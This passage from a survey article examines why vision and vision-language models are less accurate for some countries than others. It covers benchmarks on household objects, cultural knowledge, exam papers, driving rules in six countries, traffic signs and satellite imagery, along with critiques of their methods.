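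Accuracy can differ between countries for three reasons. The model may have been trained on few images of the local version of an object, so it doesn't recognise a one-burner stove as a stove. It may lack local knowledge, so it can identify a dish but not the festival at which people eat it. The test may also be harder, or its labels less fair, for some countries than for others.

### Soap, stoves and fences

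DeVries and colleagues note that a few labels in Dollar Street describe what an object is for, so a "refrigerator" in a poor household may be a pot that keeps things cool. A system that answers "pot" is then marked wrong. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) relabels the collection by function, using descriptions that GPT-4o wrote and native participants checked. A description such as "keeps food cool" would fit both the pot and the electric refrigerator.

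The number of images per country also varies, from 45 for Canada to 4,704 for India in the version that *Culture Affordance Atlas* uses. If a model scores 80% in both countries, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points for Canada and 1 point for India. The real margins are wider because several photographs can come from the same home.

Photographs from different countries may also differ in difficulty. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared each of about 14,000 Dollar Street images with three typical images of the same kind of object, noting differences in pose, occlusion, size, style and type. Labels like these help to separate the causes of errors, because a half-hidden stove is hard to recognise in any country, while an unusual type of stove is hard mainly for a model trained on few examples of it.

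Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GeoDE*, controlled the photography instead. They paid more than 4,500 people in six world regions to take new pictures of 40 types of object. The object had to be well lit, unobstructed and at least a quarter of the image. The 61,940 pictures are spread roughly evenly over regions and objects, yet the gap remained (accuracy in per cent):

| Model | Europe | Americas | West Asia | Southeast Asia | East Asia | Africa |
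|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 69.9 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 67.3 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| CLIP | 85.8 | 84.4 | 84.0 | 81.9 | 79.9 | 78.7 |

Poor photography therefore can't explain the whole difference. The gaps for single objects are larger. CLIP recognised 88% of fences in Europe but 60% in Africa, and 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia. For 21 of the 40 objects, CLIP's best or worst regional accuracy fell outside the range expected if the images were split into six groups at random, even after a strict correction for testing 40 objects.

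Overlapping labels still make some scores hard to interpret. CLIP recognised only 37% of dustbins, but the 40 names it had to choose from also included "waste container". The low score may be due more to the two similar names than to any inability to recognise a bin.

General progress can make a model much more accurate everywhere without narrowing the gap between regions. CLIP was about 16 percentage points more accurate than the ImageNet model in both Europe and Africa, so the gap between the two regions stayed at 7 points. CLIP's error rate in Africa was 1.5 times its rate in Europe, up from 1.2 times for the ImageNet model.

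VLMs from 2024 and 2025 are much more capable than CLIP, but the newer regional tests mostly use harder questions, about customs, food and festivals. Their results can't show whether the old accuracy gap between countries on everyday items such as soap and stoves has closed.

### Where the training images come from

The most obvious explanation for the gap is that models see few images from some countries. Web images rarely come with a reliable location, so Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, worked from captions. They studied three large public collections, Re-LAION (a cleaned version of LAION), DataComp and CC12M, and took up to a million image-caption pairs for each of 20 common things, such as houses, roads, cars, kitchens and flags. The method has four steps:

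1. Gemini 2.5 Flash picks out any place names in the caption.
2. A search of GeoNames, a database of places, returns the closest matches with their countries.
3. Gemini chooses the country, using the matches and the rest of the caption. This helps with names like Cambridge, which is a city in both Britain and the United States.
4. A classifier discards images that don't show the thing in question, since a caption about a house may accompany a portrait of its owner.

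On 5,000 captions that the researchers had labelled by hand, the method had a precision of 91% and a recall of 93%.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48.0% of the English captions that name a place, while all of Africa accounts for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. But South America's share rises to 26.4% in the Spanish part of Re-LAION. This fits DeVries and colleagues' 2019 explanation that collecting images with English words leaves out images tagged in other languages.

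A country's share of the images correlates strongly with its total GDP (0.82), but in Re-LAION only weakly with GDP per person (0.22) and population (0.26). Basu and colleagues conclude that wealthier countries appear more often. Their figures support this for countries with large economies, but hardly for countries with high GDP per person. It is also odd that total GDP correlates so much more strongly than population or GDP per person, since it is the product of the two. The correlations may use raw values instead of ranks, in which case the United States, with the largest economy and a very large share of the images, could produce much of the 0.82 by itself. For houses alone, the correlation with total GDP is only 0.28.

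More images don't always mean more variety. Basu and colleagues measure variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of truly different images in a set. In Re-LAION, a country's score correlates moderately with its number of images (0.54). Norway has more images than Mexico but less variety, because many of its pictures show mountains, views and bridges. A model trained on them might still see few everyday Norwegian scenes, such as kitchens.

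Kitchen captions also give the method the least location information. More than half of all captions name no place, and in Re-LAION the share is 83% for kitchens and 20% for flags. People may be more likely to name the country when it is unusual for their readers, so American homes could make up an even larger share of the images whose captions name no place. Each country's share could also differ in the training data of commercial VLMs, which is undisclosed.

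Basu and colleagues counted images but didn't test recognition. Showing that missing images lower accuracy requires changing the training data, as Koh and colleagues did in their satellite experiments. Ramaswamy and colleagues added GeoDE images to ImageNet training data and report improvements of 9.0% on Dollar Street and 20.9% on held-out GeoDE images. The Dollar Street gain is more convincing because its images come from different photographers than GeoDE's.

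The larger gain may partly reflect GeoDE's style of photography. A simple classifier could tell GeoDE images from Dollar Street images 96% of the time. In another test, on 13 types of object found in both collections, a model needed 3,000 GeoDE images to do as well on Dollar Street as one trained on 250 Dollar Street images. Both collections are geographically diverse, so geographic coverage isn't the only thing that makes a training image useful.

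### Local knowledge, with and without a picture

A model can also fail because it doesn't know a local fact. Text questions test this directly, since no image is involved. *BLEnD-Vis* (October 2025) covers everyday culture in 16 regions, with 21,782 multiple-choice questions in each of three forms. One form names a region and asks, for instance, which food people eat there on some occasion. A second names the food and asks for the region. The third replaces the name with a picture. Average accuracy over 12 VLMs was as follows for seven of the regions, in per cent, where guessing would give 25:

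| Region | Text, find the item | Text, find the region | Picture, find the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.9 | 77.4 | 80.9 |
| China | 61.9 | 67.8 | 82.2 |
| Spain | 58.2 | 55.2 | 72.9 |
| Northern Nigeria | 44.4 | 48.3 | 67.1 |
| Ethiopia | 43.8 | 37.5 | 64.7 |
| Algeria | 50.7 | 36.8 | 53.3 |
| North Korea | 49.5 | 35.5 | 55.5 |

The first column is the best evidence that the models lack local knowledge. They had no picture to misread, yet they were 21 points less accurate on Ethiopia than on the United States.

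When the question is reversed, the accuracy gap between the United States and North Korea grows from 15 points to 42, although the average over all 16 regions falls by only 2 points. This is likely because models choose a well-known country when they are unsure, which adds correct answers for the United States and removes them for North Korea. Part of the larger gap would then reflect a preference for certain answers rather than a lack of knowledge about the place. Counting how often each model wrongly answers "United States" would show how large that part is.

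Pictures raised accuracy in every region, by 3 points for the United States and 27 for Ethiopia. However, the image generator Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made them from prompts that included the region. A picture of an Ethiopian meal may therefore include a tablecloth or clothing that gives away the answer even if the food doesn't. The models' accuracy differed by only 1.7% between generated pictures and real photographs that people had selected, so this is less of a worry for the overall average. It could still matter for regions that the generator stereotypes.

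BLEnD-Vis is one of the few tests that vary region and presentation together. For the second and third forms, average agreement between text and picture is 62.53%, and average joint accuracy is 42.19%. GPT-4o has the highest joint accuracy, at 60.83%. If a model's success with the text and its success with the picture were independent, the 12 models' accuracies would produce an average joint accuracy of about 37%. The actual average is only 5 points higher, so a correct text answer is a weak predictor of a correct answer from the picture.

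The regional accuracies limit the possible joint accuracy for each country, according to the formula for paired tests given earlier. Averaged over the models, joint accuracy must be at least 58% for the United States and at most 35% for North Korea. A model that answers reliably in both forms about one country can therefore be unreliable about another.

Some wrong answers may come from unfamiliarity with the task. Fine-tuning four models on the text questions raised their average accuracy on pictures by 16 points, and PaliGemma2-10B rose from 52.7% to 92.6%. The training and test questions came from different templates, so the models can't have memorized the answers. The size of PaliGemma2's gain suggests that it had learned how to handle this kind of question, and that its earlier score understated its knowledge.

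### Differences between Indian states

National averages can hide differences within a country. *IndicVisionBench* (Faraz, Akash and colleagues, 2025) contains about 5,000 images from India, including monuments, food, festivals and scanned pages, with questions in English and ten Indian languages. Grouping the images by state and varying the language of the question helps separate the effect of the image's content from the effect of the question's language.

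Gemini 2.5 Flash did well on images from most regions but had trouble with those from the Odia-speaking region in every language, including English, so difficulty reading Odia questions can't be the explanation. The model might have had difficulty reading Odia signs in the pictures, since it also made many errors transcribing Odia pages, though it made more in Malayalam. The researchers aimed for roughly 100 web images per state, so the finding probably rests on a modest number of images.

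Across the models, accuracy was highest for English questions, followed by Hindi and Bengali. Asking about a state in its own language did not consistently improve accuracy. A user in Odisha could therefore get less accurate answers both because of what the photograph shows and because the question is in Odia.

The images matter in this benchmark. On a separate set of 106 images, with the same questions in all 11 languages, removing the image lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for short English answers from 8.2 to 4.1 out of 10. The model presumably kept half its score because the question and general knowledge often allow a partly correct answer. A state whose customs appear in more web text could therefore score higher even if the model interprets its photographs no better.

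Questions with a false assumption expose weak knowledge more clearly than multiple-choice questions do, apparently because noticing that a question is wrong requires much more knowledge than choosing from a list. A question might place a dance in the wrong state and ask why people there perform it, and the model has to reject the premise. In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.8 out of 10 on such questions, GPT-4o scored 3.0, and the four models with about 7 billion parameters scored less than 0.7. The same small models got 69 to 85% of multiple-choice questions right.

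Gemini 2.5 Flash also had fairly even scores across the 13 topics, while weaker models' scores varied more. This suggests that some gaps shrink as models improve, but the comparison isn't neutral because Gemini models drafted the questions before people corrected them.

### When the test creates the gap

Exam papers provide an extreme example of a regional gap that is easy to misread. Kim, Gil and colleagues (2026), in *EuraGovExam*, gave 28 VLMs more than 8,000 scanned multiple-choice questions from civil service exams in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, India and the European Union. The whole question is in the image, in its original language. Four of the models scored as follows, in per cent:

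| Model | Japan | India | South Korea | EU | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.6 | 69.2 | 91.1 | 88.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 68.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.7 | 51.7 | 84.5 | 89.5 | 97.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3 | 66.5 | 74.4 | 89.0 | 96.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scored 96.1% on Taiwanese questions and 31.3% on Japanese ones. (The paper's main results give slightly different figures, 97.5% and 29.6%.) The exams also differ in language, layout, subjects and difficulty, so the low Japanese score does not show that the model knows almost nothing about Japan. Japanese pages may have vertical text and small pronunciation marks beside the characters, and Kim and colleagues suggest that these cause much of the model's trouble.

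Layout alone can't explain the result, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model from the same company, got 87.6% of the same Japanese questions right. Kim and colleagues' table suggests that something went wrong in the newer models, although the paper describes Japanese documents as a persistent challenge that newer models haven't resolved.

Scoring may explain the difference, because a program looks for a final line in a fixed form and marks a missing or badly formed answer as wrong. If Gemini 3 Pro gave a valid answer to only 35% of the Japanese questions and got 90% of those right, it would score about 31%. Publishing the share of invalid answers for each country would show whether this happened. Giving the models the same questions as typed text would then show whether they struggle with the page or with the content.

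India is the hardest region for the two strongest models in the table. Only about one question in eight is Indian, but Indian questions make up 30 of the 50 that all 28 models got wrong. Kim and colleagues attribute these failures to complex scripts, dense tables and specialised knowledge. Errors in the answer key would look the same in the results, but two rounds of checks should have caught most of them.

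The paper also reports that scores vary 2.5 times as much between regions as between subjects. The regional comparison uses exams that different governments wrote for different candidates, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't establish script as the cause. Reweighting for difficulty, using ratings based on human candidates' results, could make the comparison fairer.

BLEnD-Vis may mislabel some answers because it treats Indonesia and West Java, which is part of Indonesia, as separate regions. A check removes questions with more than one known answer among the options, but it can only catch overlaps recorded in the original survey. If a West Javan dish is common across the country but the survey data don't show this, "Indonesia" would count as wrong. The models' average accuracy on pictures was 59% for West Java and 73% for Indonesia, and such cases could account for some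 of that gap.

### Small regional gaps

Some comparisons find little difference between regions. Koh and colleagues left a driving dataset out of *WILDS* for this reason, as described earlier. In *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?*, Liu and Zhang (2026) had Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, produce clips of landmarks from a worldwide list of 500. People then rated how closely each clip matched a real photograph, from 0 to 5. Clips of European landmarks averaged 3.02 and clips of Asian landmarks 2.93, a difference of 0.09 with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.36. A landmark's popularity, measured by views of its Wikipedia page, correlated only weakly with its rating (0.23).

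Liu and Zhang conclude that the model's visual knowledge is relatively uniform across continents. That is reasonable for Europe and Asia, but their test for equality is lenient because it treats any difference under one point as negligible. The Americas scored 0.69 points above Asia (interval 0.38 to 0.99), which passed the test even though it is a substantial difference when ratings within a continent typically had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.9. Africa had only eight rated landmarks, far too few to show that its results match those of other continents.

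Drawing a landmark is also a different task from recognising what is in a photograph, so a model could draw landmarks from every continent equally well and still mistake a bar of soap in Nepal for food. Landmarks are the most photographed places in a country, and even a region with few web images may have plenty of its best-known temple. The prompts also named each landmark and described its architecture, which would have helped Sora 2 with unfamiliar ones. On a sample of 50, though, shorter prompts lowered an automated judge's average rating only from 3.78 to 3.49.

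## Can a driving model apply another country's road rules?

A driving model can recognise everything in a foreign street and still break the law, because the correct manoeuvre depends on local rules as well as the scene. Small open models often seem to apply another country's rule when they have to infer their location. Putting the correct rule in the prompt improves their performance a great deal, but much of the improvement doesn't depend on the image.

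The main evidence comes from GeoDrive-Bench, which Ma and colleagues released in June 2026. Its 5,053 multiple-choice questions are about road scenes in China, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and none names the country. Perception questions cover things in the scene, such as signs and signals. Prediction questions cover how road users will behave, and planning questions cover what the car should do. Region questions cover the rules of the country in the image, though the image may not show the answer.

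### Questions whose answers change at the border

Ma and colleagues started from 13 situations in which national rules or habits differ, such as turning at a red light, entering a roundabout or driving past a school. For each situation and country, they recorded a typical scene, the rule and the expected action. They also compiled a 20-section handbook for each country, covering topics from speed limits to toll roads.

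The images come from six public driving datasets, one per country. An object detector first searched the frames for objects such as traffic lights and stop lines. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, then picked the relevant frames, a task made easier by giving it the country and the rule. It also wrote a structured description of each scene. The questions combine these descriptions with the handbook, and their wrong options include actions that would be right in another country.

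To check that an answer depended on the country, the team kept the scene fixed and swapped in other countries' rules. This step and some basic quality checks cut about 17,000 candidate questions to 5,800. Experts reviewed a tenth of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed the same tenth, and the team adjusted the model's prompt until its reviews matched the experts' 91% of the time. Claude then checked the full set.

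The paper calls all 5,053 questions "human-validated", but people reviewed only about 580 directly. The 91% is also probably a little high, because the team measured it on the same questions it used to adjust the prompt. Some wrong answers presumably remain.

Some questions may not have a clear right answer, because the handbooks, which draw on Wikipedia and earlier research, sometimes describe habits as well as laws. At an Indian crossing without traffic lights, for example, drivers must yield by law, but in practice they are expected to slow down and assert themselves. A question about that crossing has one correct answer only if it specifies law or custom.

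### Below chance in Japan

Ma and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, all from 2024 or 2025. They left out commercial models, whose parameters and training data they couldn't examine, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 97.0% of the American perception questions correctly but only 16.4% of the Japanese ones. The questions have four options, so random guessing would average 25%. The published percentages imply 495 Japanese perception questions, on which guessing would usually score between 21% and 29%. Chance therefore can't explain 16.4%, and the model must systematically choose certain wrong answers.

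Many of the Japanese questions are about road signs, and Ma and colleagues give the example of the triangular stop sign described at the start. A model that couldn't make out the sign would tend to spread its guesses and score about 25%, but one that detects a downward-pointing triangle and classifies it as "give way" would score much lower. A score below chance can therefore be a sign that the model has learned a rule from the wrong country.

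A score below chance doesn't prove that the model saw the sign, however. LLaVA-1.6-7B had the lowest score on these questions, at 2.0%, yet it hardly uses the images: its accuracy on the whole benchmark was 42.2% with them and 40.5% without. A model that favors the phrase "give way" regardless of the image would also score below chance. Blind scores for the Japanese questions alone would help to separate the two explanations, but the published blind scores combine all six countries.

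Japan isn't difficult in every task either. The table compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results in Japan and the United States, in per cent. The last column is for DriveOPD, a version the team trained on the rules.

| Questions | No rule | Rule in the prompt | DriveOPD, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, perception | 16.4 | 82.4 | 97.2 |
| Japan, prediction | 45.2 | 80.0 | 74.8 |
| Japan, planning | 77.5 | 81.8 | 84.0 |
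| Japan, region | 26.7 | 41.9 | 28.1 |
| US, perception | 97.0 | 90.4 | 95.9 |
| US, prediction | 66.7 | 72.0 | 72.6 |
| US, planning | 67.0 | 79.8 | 88.8 |
| US, region | 47.1 | 59.5 | 67.6 |

Without the rule, the model did better on planning in Japan than in the United States. The scenes and questions differ between the two countries, so the 81-point gap in perception doesn't cleanly measure the effect of changing countries. The American perception questions may be easy, since even LLaVA got 64.5% of them right.

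### Is the rule all that is missing?

Ma and colleagues argue that the models usually detect the relevant cue and lack only the local rule. Their best evidence comes from the Japanese perception questions. With the rule in the prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 82.4% of them right instead of 16.4%, and InternVL3-8B got 95.8% right instead of 17.6%. The images were the same, so better vision can't explain the gains.

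The researchers also sorted by hand about 500 errors made by InternVL3-8B and its DriveOPD version. They attributed 84% of InternVL3-8B's errors in Japan and 77% in India to gaps in knowledge of the rules, rather than mistakes in seeing the scene, recognising the country or reasoning. In one case, the model had to describe a school warning sign in four countries. It recognised Japan from the writing, India from the auto-rickshaws, China from the number plates and Britain from the street layout, but described a yellow diamond every time, which is right for Japan but wrong for the other three.

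The school sign is a convincing example because the model names the country correctly and still gets the rule wrong. The percentages are less certain, since they are based on the model's written reasoning. The tests with erased objects showed that such reasoning can be a poor guide to what a model actually used.

The blind tests are harder to reconcile with the diagnosis. If a question needs both a cue from the image and a rule, the rule should be of little use to a model that can't see the image. The overall scores, in per cent, don't fit that:

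| Model | Image only | Image and rule | Neither | Rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 42.2 | 57.1 | 40.5 | 57.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.1 | 72.2 | 45.5 | 66.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.0 | 77.2 | 48.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8 | 77.7 | 47.2 | 64.6 |

InternVL3-8B scored 65.5% with the rule but no image, higher than its score with the image but no rule. Adding the rule raised its score by 16 points with the image and 17 points without it. For Gemma 3, the rule added 12 points with the image and 21 points without it.

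A likely reason is that the rule often gives away the answer. The questions come from the handbook, and the prompt contains the handbook passage that each question cites. Suppose that a question asks what the driver must do at the sign ahead, and the passage says that this country's stop sign is an inverted red triangle. A model can pick "stop" without looking at anything. (Even with neither the image nor the rule, three of the models scored nearly twice what guessing would give. Ma and colleagues attribute this partly to cautious answers such as slowing down or yielding, which are often right.)

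The image still matters. With the rule in the prompt, removing the image lowered InternVL3-8B's score by 12 points. But a rough view seems to be enough. When the three stronger models answered directly, blurring the images enough to obscure sign lettering and lane markings lowered their scores by only 2 to 3 points.

Even when given the relevant passage, InternVL3-8B got only 61% of the region questions right, and 50.5% of the Japanese ones. If the model had lacked only knowledge of the rule, these should have been among the easiest questions in the benchmark. Perhaps the passages didn't always contain the answer, or the answer key was wrong.

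The diagnosis probably holds for the Japanese stop sign, where the gain is very large and the confusion is easy to understand, but it is too strong for the benchmark as a whole. Those 495 questions are a tenth of the total, yet they account for about half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gain from having the rule. In perception, the rule raised that model's score in Japan and slightly in India, and lowered it in the other four countries.

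### Wrong rules, whole handbooks and written reasoning

A car could carry the rules of every country in its memory and look up the right ones. Ma and colleagues tested two ways in which this could go wrong. In one, the prompt contained an irrelevant rule from another section of the same country's handbook. In the other, it contained the whole handbook, and the model had to find the relevant passage. InternVL3-8B's results were as follows, in per cent, with the first column calculated from its scores by country:

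| Questions | No rule | Right rule | Wrong rule | Whole handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 62.6 | 88.3 | 62.7 | 88.3 |
| Prediction | 69.6 | 75.8 | 59.8 | 73.3 |
| Planning | 76.2 | 81.2 | 65.2 | 82.7 |
| Region | 37.5 | 61.2 | 39.8 | 62.3 |

Ma and colleagues compare the wrong rule with the right one, find large drops, and conclude that models follow whatever rule they receive without checking it against the scene. The drops are smaller when the wrong rule is compared with no rule, and they depend on the task. The wrong rule made almost no difference on perception and region questions. On prediction and planning, it lowered InternVL3-8B's score by about 10 points, so it did mislead the model there. Over all four tasks, InternVL3-8B, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored between 1 and 4 points lower with the wrong rule than with no rule.

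The test may miss the most dangerous mistake, which is following a relevant rule from the wrong country. An irrelevant rule about Japanese parking is fairly easy to ignore at a junction. But a car that has just crossed a border, or that has the wrong country in its settings, would receive another country's rule for the situation it is in, and nothing in the rule's wording would reveal the error.

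The results with the whole handbook are more encouraging than Ma and colleagues suggest. They report that the untrained models did noticeably worse when they had to search it, but of the three in the published table, only Qwen3-VL-8B did. Its score fell from 79% to 50% on prediction and from 83% to 51% on planning. InternVL3-8B and Gemma 3 did about as well with the handbook as with the exact passage. Ma and colleagues describe the handbook as covering several countries in the main text, but only one in the appendix. A handbook for one country is easier to use because the model can't pick another country's rule from it.

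Satellite navigation already gives a real car its location, so one country's handbook may be enough. GeoDrive-Bench withholds the country because Ma and colleagues want to test whether a model can infer it from the scene, and they reasonably argue that looking up rules by country name wouldn't test that. But a model that fails because it can't infer the country could still drive legally if given its location and the local rules.

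Asking the models to reason in writing, without supplying a rule, lowered accuracy for five of the seven, while LLaVA and Llama 3.2 gained 1 to 2 points. The prompt told the models to identify the country, state its rule, describe the scene and then answer. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 50.5% overall, and from 63.1% to 35.8% on British planning questions.

One possible cause is that the model guesses the wrong country in the first step and the later steps build on that guess. The 512-token limit on responses could also have cut off some answers. But the prompts that included a rule also asked for four written steps under the same limit, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 77.7% with them. So the limit probably isn't the main cause, unless the model writes longer responses when it has no rule to apply.

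### Teaching a model with its own better-informed answers

DriveOPD, short for Drive On-Policy Distillation, is an attempt to store the rules in the model so that the prompt doesn't have to contain them. It starts with two copies of the same VLM. The teacher copy receives the image, the question and the country's handbook, with country names replaced by "this country". The student copy receives only the image and the question. Training repeats three steps:

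1. The student writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. At each token of that text, the teacher calculates how likely it would consider every possible next token, given the handbook.
3. The student adjusts its parameters to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher never changes.

The loss that the student minimises is

L = (1/N) · Σ KL( π_T(· | x, q, r, y_<t) ‖ π_S(· | x, q, y_<t) )

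where x is the image, q the question, r the handbook, y_<t the text before token t, and N the number of tokens. π_T and π_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to the next token. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(k) · ln( P(k) / Q(k) )

Suppose the next word can only be "stop" or "yield". If the teacher gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.2, the divergence is 1.15. When the student's probability rises to 0.8, the divergence falls to 0.04. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

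This training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 57.9% to 75.7% without any rule in the prompt, and InternVL3-8B's from 61.0% to 77.3%. Accuracy also varied less across the six countries, with the standard deviation for Qwen2.5-VL-7B falling from 12.0 points to 4.5.

Ma and colleagues trained and tested the student on the same 5,053 questions, though, which make up the whole benchmark. During training, the student saw every test image and question, along with the preferences of a teacher that had the rules. It never saw the answer key, so they point out that this isn't label leakage in the usual sense. But the teacher's preferences were probably a good substitute for the key, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 70% of the questions right when it had just the relevant rule in its prompt. The 75.7% shows that the training worked on these questions, but it doesn't estimate how well the student would do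 at a new junction in Tokyo, let alone in a seventh country.

The gains are uneven as well. The Japanese perception questions account for almost half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's improvement. On everything else, it rose from about 62% to 73%. Its score on Japanese region questions barely moved, from 26.7% to 28.1%, which is still close to guessing. A model that had absorbed the Japanese handbook should have done better. It may have learned what one kind of sign means and not much else about driving in Japan. (The InternVL3 version did improve on those questions, from 27.1% to 48.6%, but it got worse at perception in China, falling from 75.3% to 66.8%.)

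The simplest fix would be to train on some scenes from each country and test on others. Holding out a whole country would be a different test, because training on British and American rules cannot teach a model that a Japanese stop sign is a triangle. A student model that had never received the Japanese handbook could fail even if the training method were sound. Putting the new country's handbook in the prompt would make the test more informative, because it would show whether training on five sets of rules makes a model better at applying a sixth or more likely to ignore it.

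### Trained in China, tested abroad

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot-4K*, separated their training and test data by country. They collected 3,847 hours of driving video from YouTube and Bilibili, covering 63 countries and regions, and cut it into five-second clips. They fine-tuned the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 200,000 samples from China and tested it on data from other countries. In a second experiment, they trained it on countries that drive on the right and tested it on countries that drive on the left.

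The model has to describe the scene, rate its risk, judge the distance and direction of other road users, name the car's next action and predict its path over three seconds. The table gives scores out of 100, where higher is better. The planning score combines the next action with measures of speed, direction and path. The first row is for a model trained and tested on a mixture of regions.

| Training and test data | Description | Risk | Distances and directions | Next action | Planning |
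|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, mixture | 93.7 | 78.7 | 74.5 | 29.5 | 51.2 |
| China, Europe | 92.6 | 75.3 | 73.9 | 12.7 | 57.6 |
| China, Japan and Korea | 92.5 | 71.0 | 73.7 | 12.8 | 57.4 |
| China, United States | 92.7 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 11.7 | 59.7 |
| China, other countries | 92.0 | 70.1 | 75.8 | 12.7 | 63.4 |
| Right-hand traffic, left-hand traffic | 93.7 | 78.8 | 75.1 | 11.0 | 58.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that descriptions carry over well to new regions and that planning suffers most, especially the choice of the next action. The claim about descriptions is plausible, but the descriptions follow a fixed form (weather, time of day, type of road, number of lanes), so the country can make little difference to them.

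The second half is hard to confirm because the table has no score for the China-trained model on Chinese roads, so nobody can calculate how much accuracy it lost abroad. The mixed model is an imperfect substitute because its training and test data both differ. Compared with the mixed model, the China-trained model's next-action score is lower by more than half, but its overall planning score is 6 to 12 points higher. That increase more likely comes from differences in the difficulty of the test clips than from the model planning better in countries it has never seen.

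The next-action score is also an unreliable measure. Each action combines a change in speed (accelerating, braking or holding constant) with a direction (left, right or straight). If a model has to get both parts right, random guessing would score about 11%, which is roughly what the models score abroad. GPT-4o, with no training on the task, scored 15.8%. The correct action is whatever the driver in the video did, which software estimates from the images. A change in speed of half a kilometre per hour per second counts as accelerating or braking, and a driver's speed can easily vary by that much for reasons unrelated to the country.

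This kind of test can miss the most important error when traffic changes sides, which is turning onto the wrong side of the road. The test is open-loop, meaning it compares the predicted path with the recorded one and the prediction never moves a car. On a straight road, a model trained on right-hand traffic can predict three seconds of British driving well by continuing in the same lane. At the next turn, it might head for the right-hand side of the new road. In a closed-loop test, the model's output steers a simulated or real car, so after that mistake the car would face oncoming traffic and the model would have to recover.

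### Naming signs from a region left out of training

Recognising foreign signs seems to be much easier than applying foreign rules. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, combined many public collections into TS-1M, a set of over a million cropped sign images in 454 categories. For each of nine countries, they removed that country's test collection from the training data, along with images of the same region from every other source. They then fine-tuned a model on the rest and tested it on the missing collection. (A tenth collection covers the whole world, so they removed only the collection itself.)

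The scores below, in per cent, are for four of their 19 models. ResNet50 and ConvNeXt are ordinary image classifiers, and LLaVA is version 1.5 with 7 billion parameters.

| Model | China | Iran | Poland | United States | All ten collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.0 | 94.5 | 97.2 | 95.5 | 93.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 94.4 | 91.9 | 86.2 | 95.2 | 91.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 90.7 | 94.1 | 95.7 | 91.7 | 90.4 |
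| ResNet50 | 92.6 | 91.4 | 84.6 | 90.7 | 89.0 |

CLIP was the most accurate model on nine of the ten collections, but the other three vision-language models tested, including LLaVA, had lower averages than ConvNeXt. Zhao and colleagues still take CLIP's result as evidence for vision-language models in general. In these tests, training mattered more than the type of model. Before fine-tuning, CLIP correctly named only 6.6% of the signs in the main test set.

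Several things could explain why these scores are far higher than the 16.4% on Japanese perception. The sign fills the picture, and the model only has to name its category. None of the nine countries is Japan. They include Germany, Belgium, Poland, Slovenia and Russia, whose signs look much alike, so a model trained without Polish signs could still learn from German ones, unless "region" means the whole of Europe. As with the driving videos, there is no score for the same test images after training that includes the region, so we don't know how much leaving it out lowers the score.

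Zhao and colleagues also added rules to the text, and their results look like the opposite of those from GeoDrive-Bench. CLIP classifies a sign by comparing the image with a short text for each category and choosing the closest match. When the team added the traffic rule to every category's text, the accuracy of a CLIP model fine-tuned on names alone fell from 95.5% to 74.5%. LLaVA writes out the name of the sign, and its accuracy fell less, from 94.1% to 86.9%. After fine-tuning with both the rules and descriptions of typical scenes, CLIP scored 95.8% and LLaVA scored 97.0% with the longer texts.

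The tasks differ enough to explain the contrast. In GeoDrive-Bench, the rule often contains the answer to the question. In the sign test, every category comes with a rule, so the added text doesn't show which category is correct, and a model that learned to match images with short names has to match them with paragraphs instead. A rule in the prompt is therefore more likely to help when the model has to decide what to do at a sign than when it has to identify the sign.

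## How well do satellite-image models transfer to new places, alone and with a new sensor?

The same kind of object can look different in two countries. Roofing varies, as described earlier, and farmland may be divided into many small plots or a few large rectangles. The background also changes with vegetation and season, so a field that is green in June may be bare earth in December. Resolution often differs too, because it depends on which satellites have photographed a place. A car 4.5 metres long spans 15 pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel but fewer than 5 at one metre. A model may therefore do worse in a new country because of how objects look there, the season or the image resolution.

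Models usually lose accuracy in new places, often a lot. But few tests change only the place, and the combined effect of a new place and a new sensor is still largely unmeasured.

### Functional Map of the World

The best-known early test is FMoW-WILDS, the land-use task from Koh and colleagues described earlier. Its images come from Functional Map of the World, a global collection, and fall into 62 categories such as "shopping mall" or "road bridge". In the worst region, accuracy was 32.3%, compared with 48.6% for the model trained on the mixture.

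The training images come from all five regions, though in unequal numbers, and only the years in the test are new. FMoW-WILDS therefore measures how well a model handles change over time in regions with unequal amounts of training data. It doesn't measure how well the model performs in a country absent from that data.

*OT on the Map* (2026) removes most of the difference in time by keeping only the images from 2016 and 2017. It also replaces the five continents with 25 countries or regions, since places on the same continent can differ as much as places on different ones. This leaves 152,196 of the 523,846 images. The 25 are those with the most training images, so the comparison omits the countries with the least data, where models might do worst.

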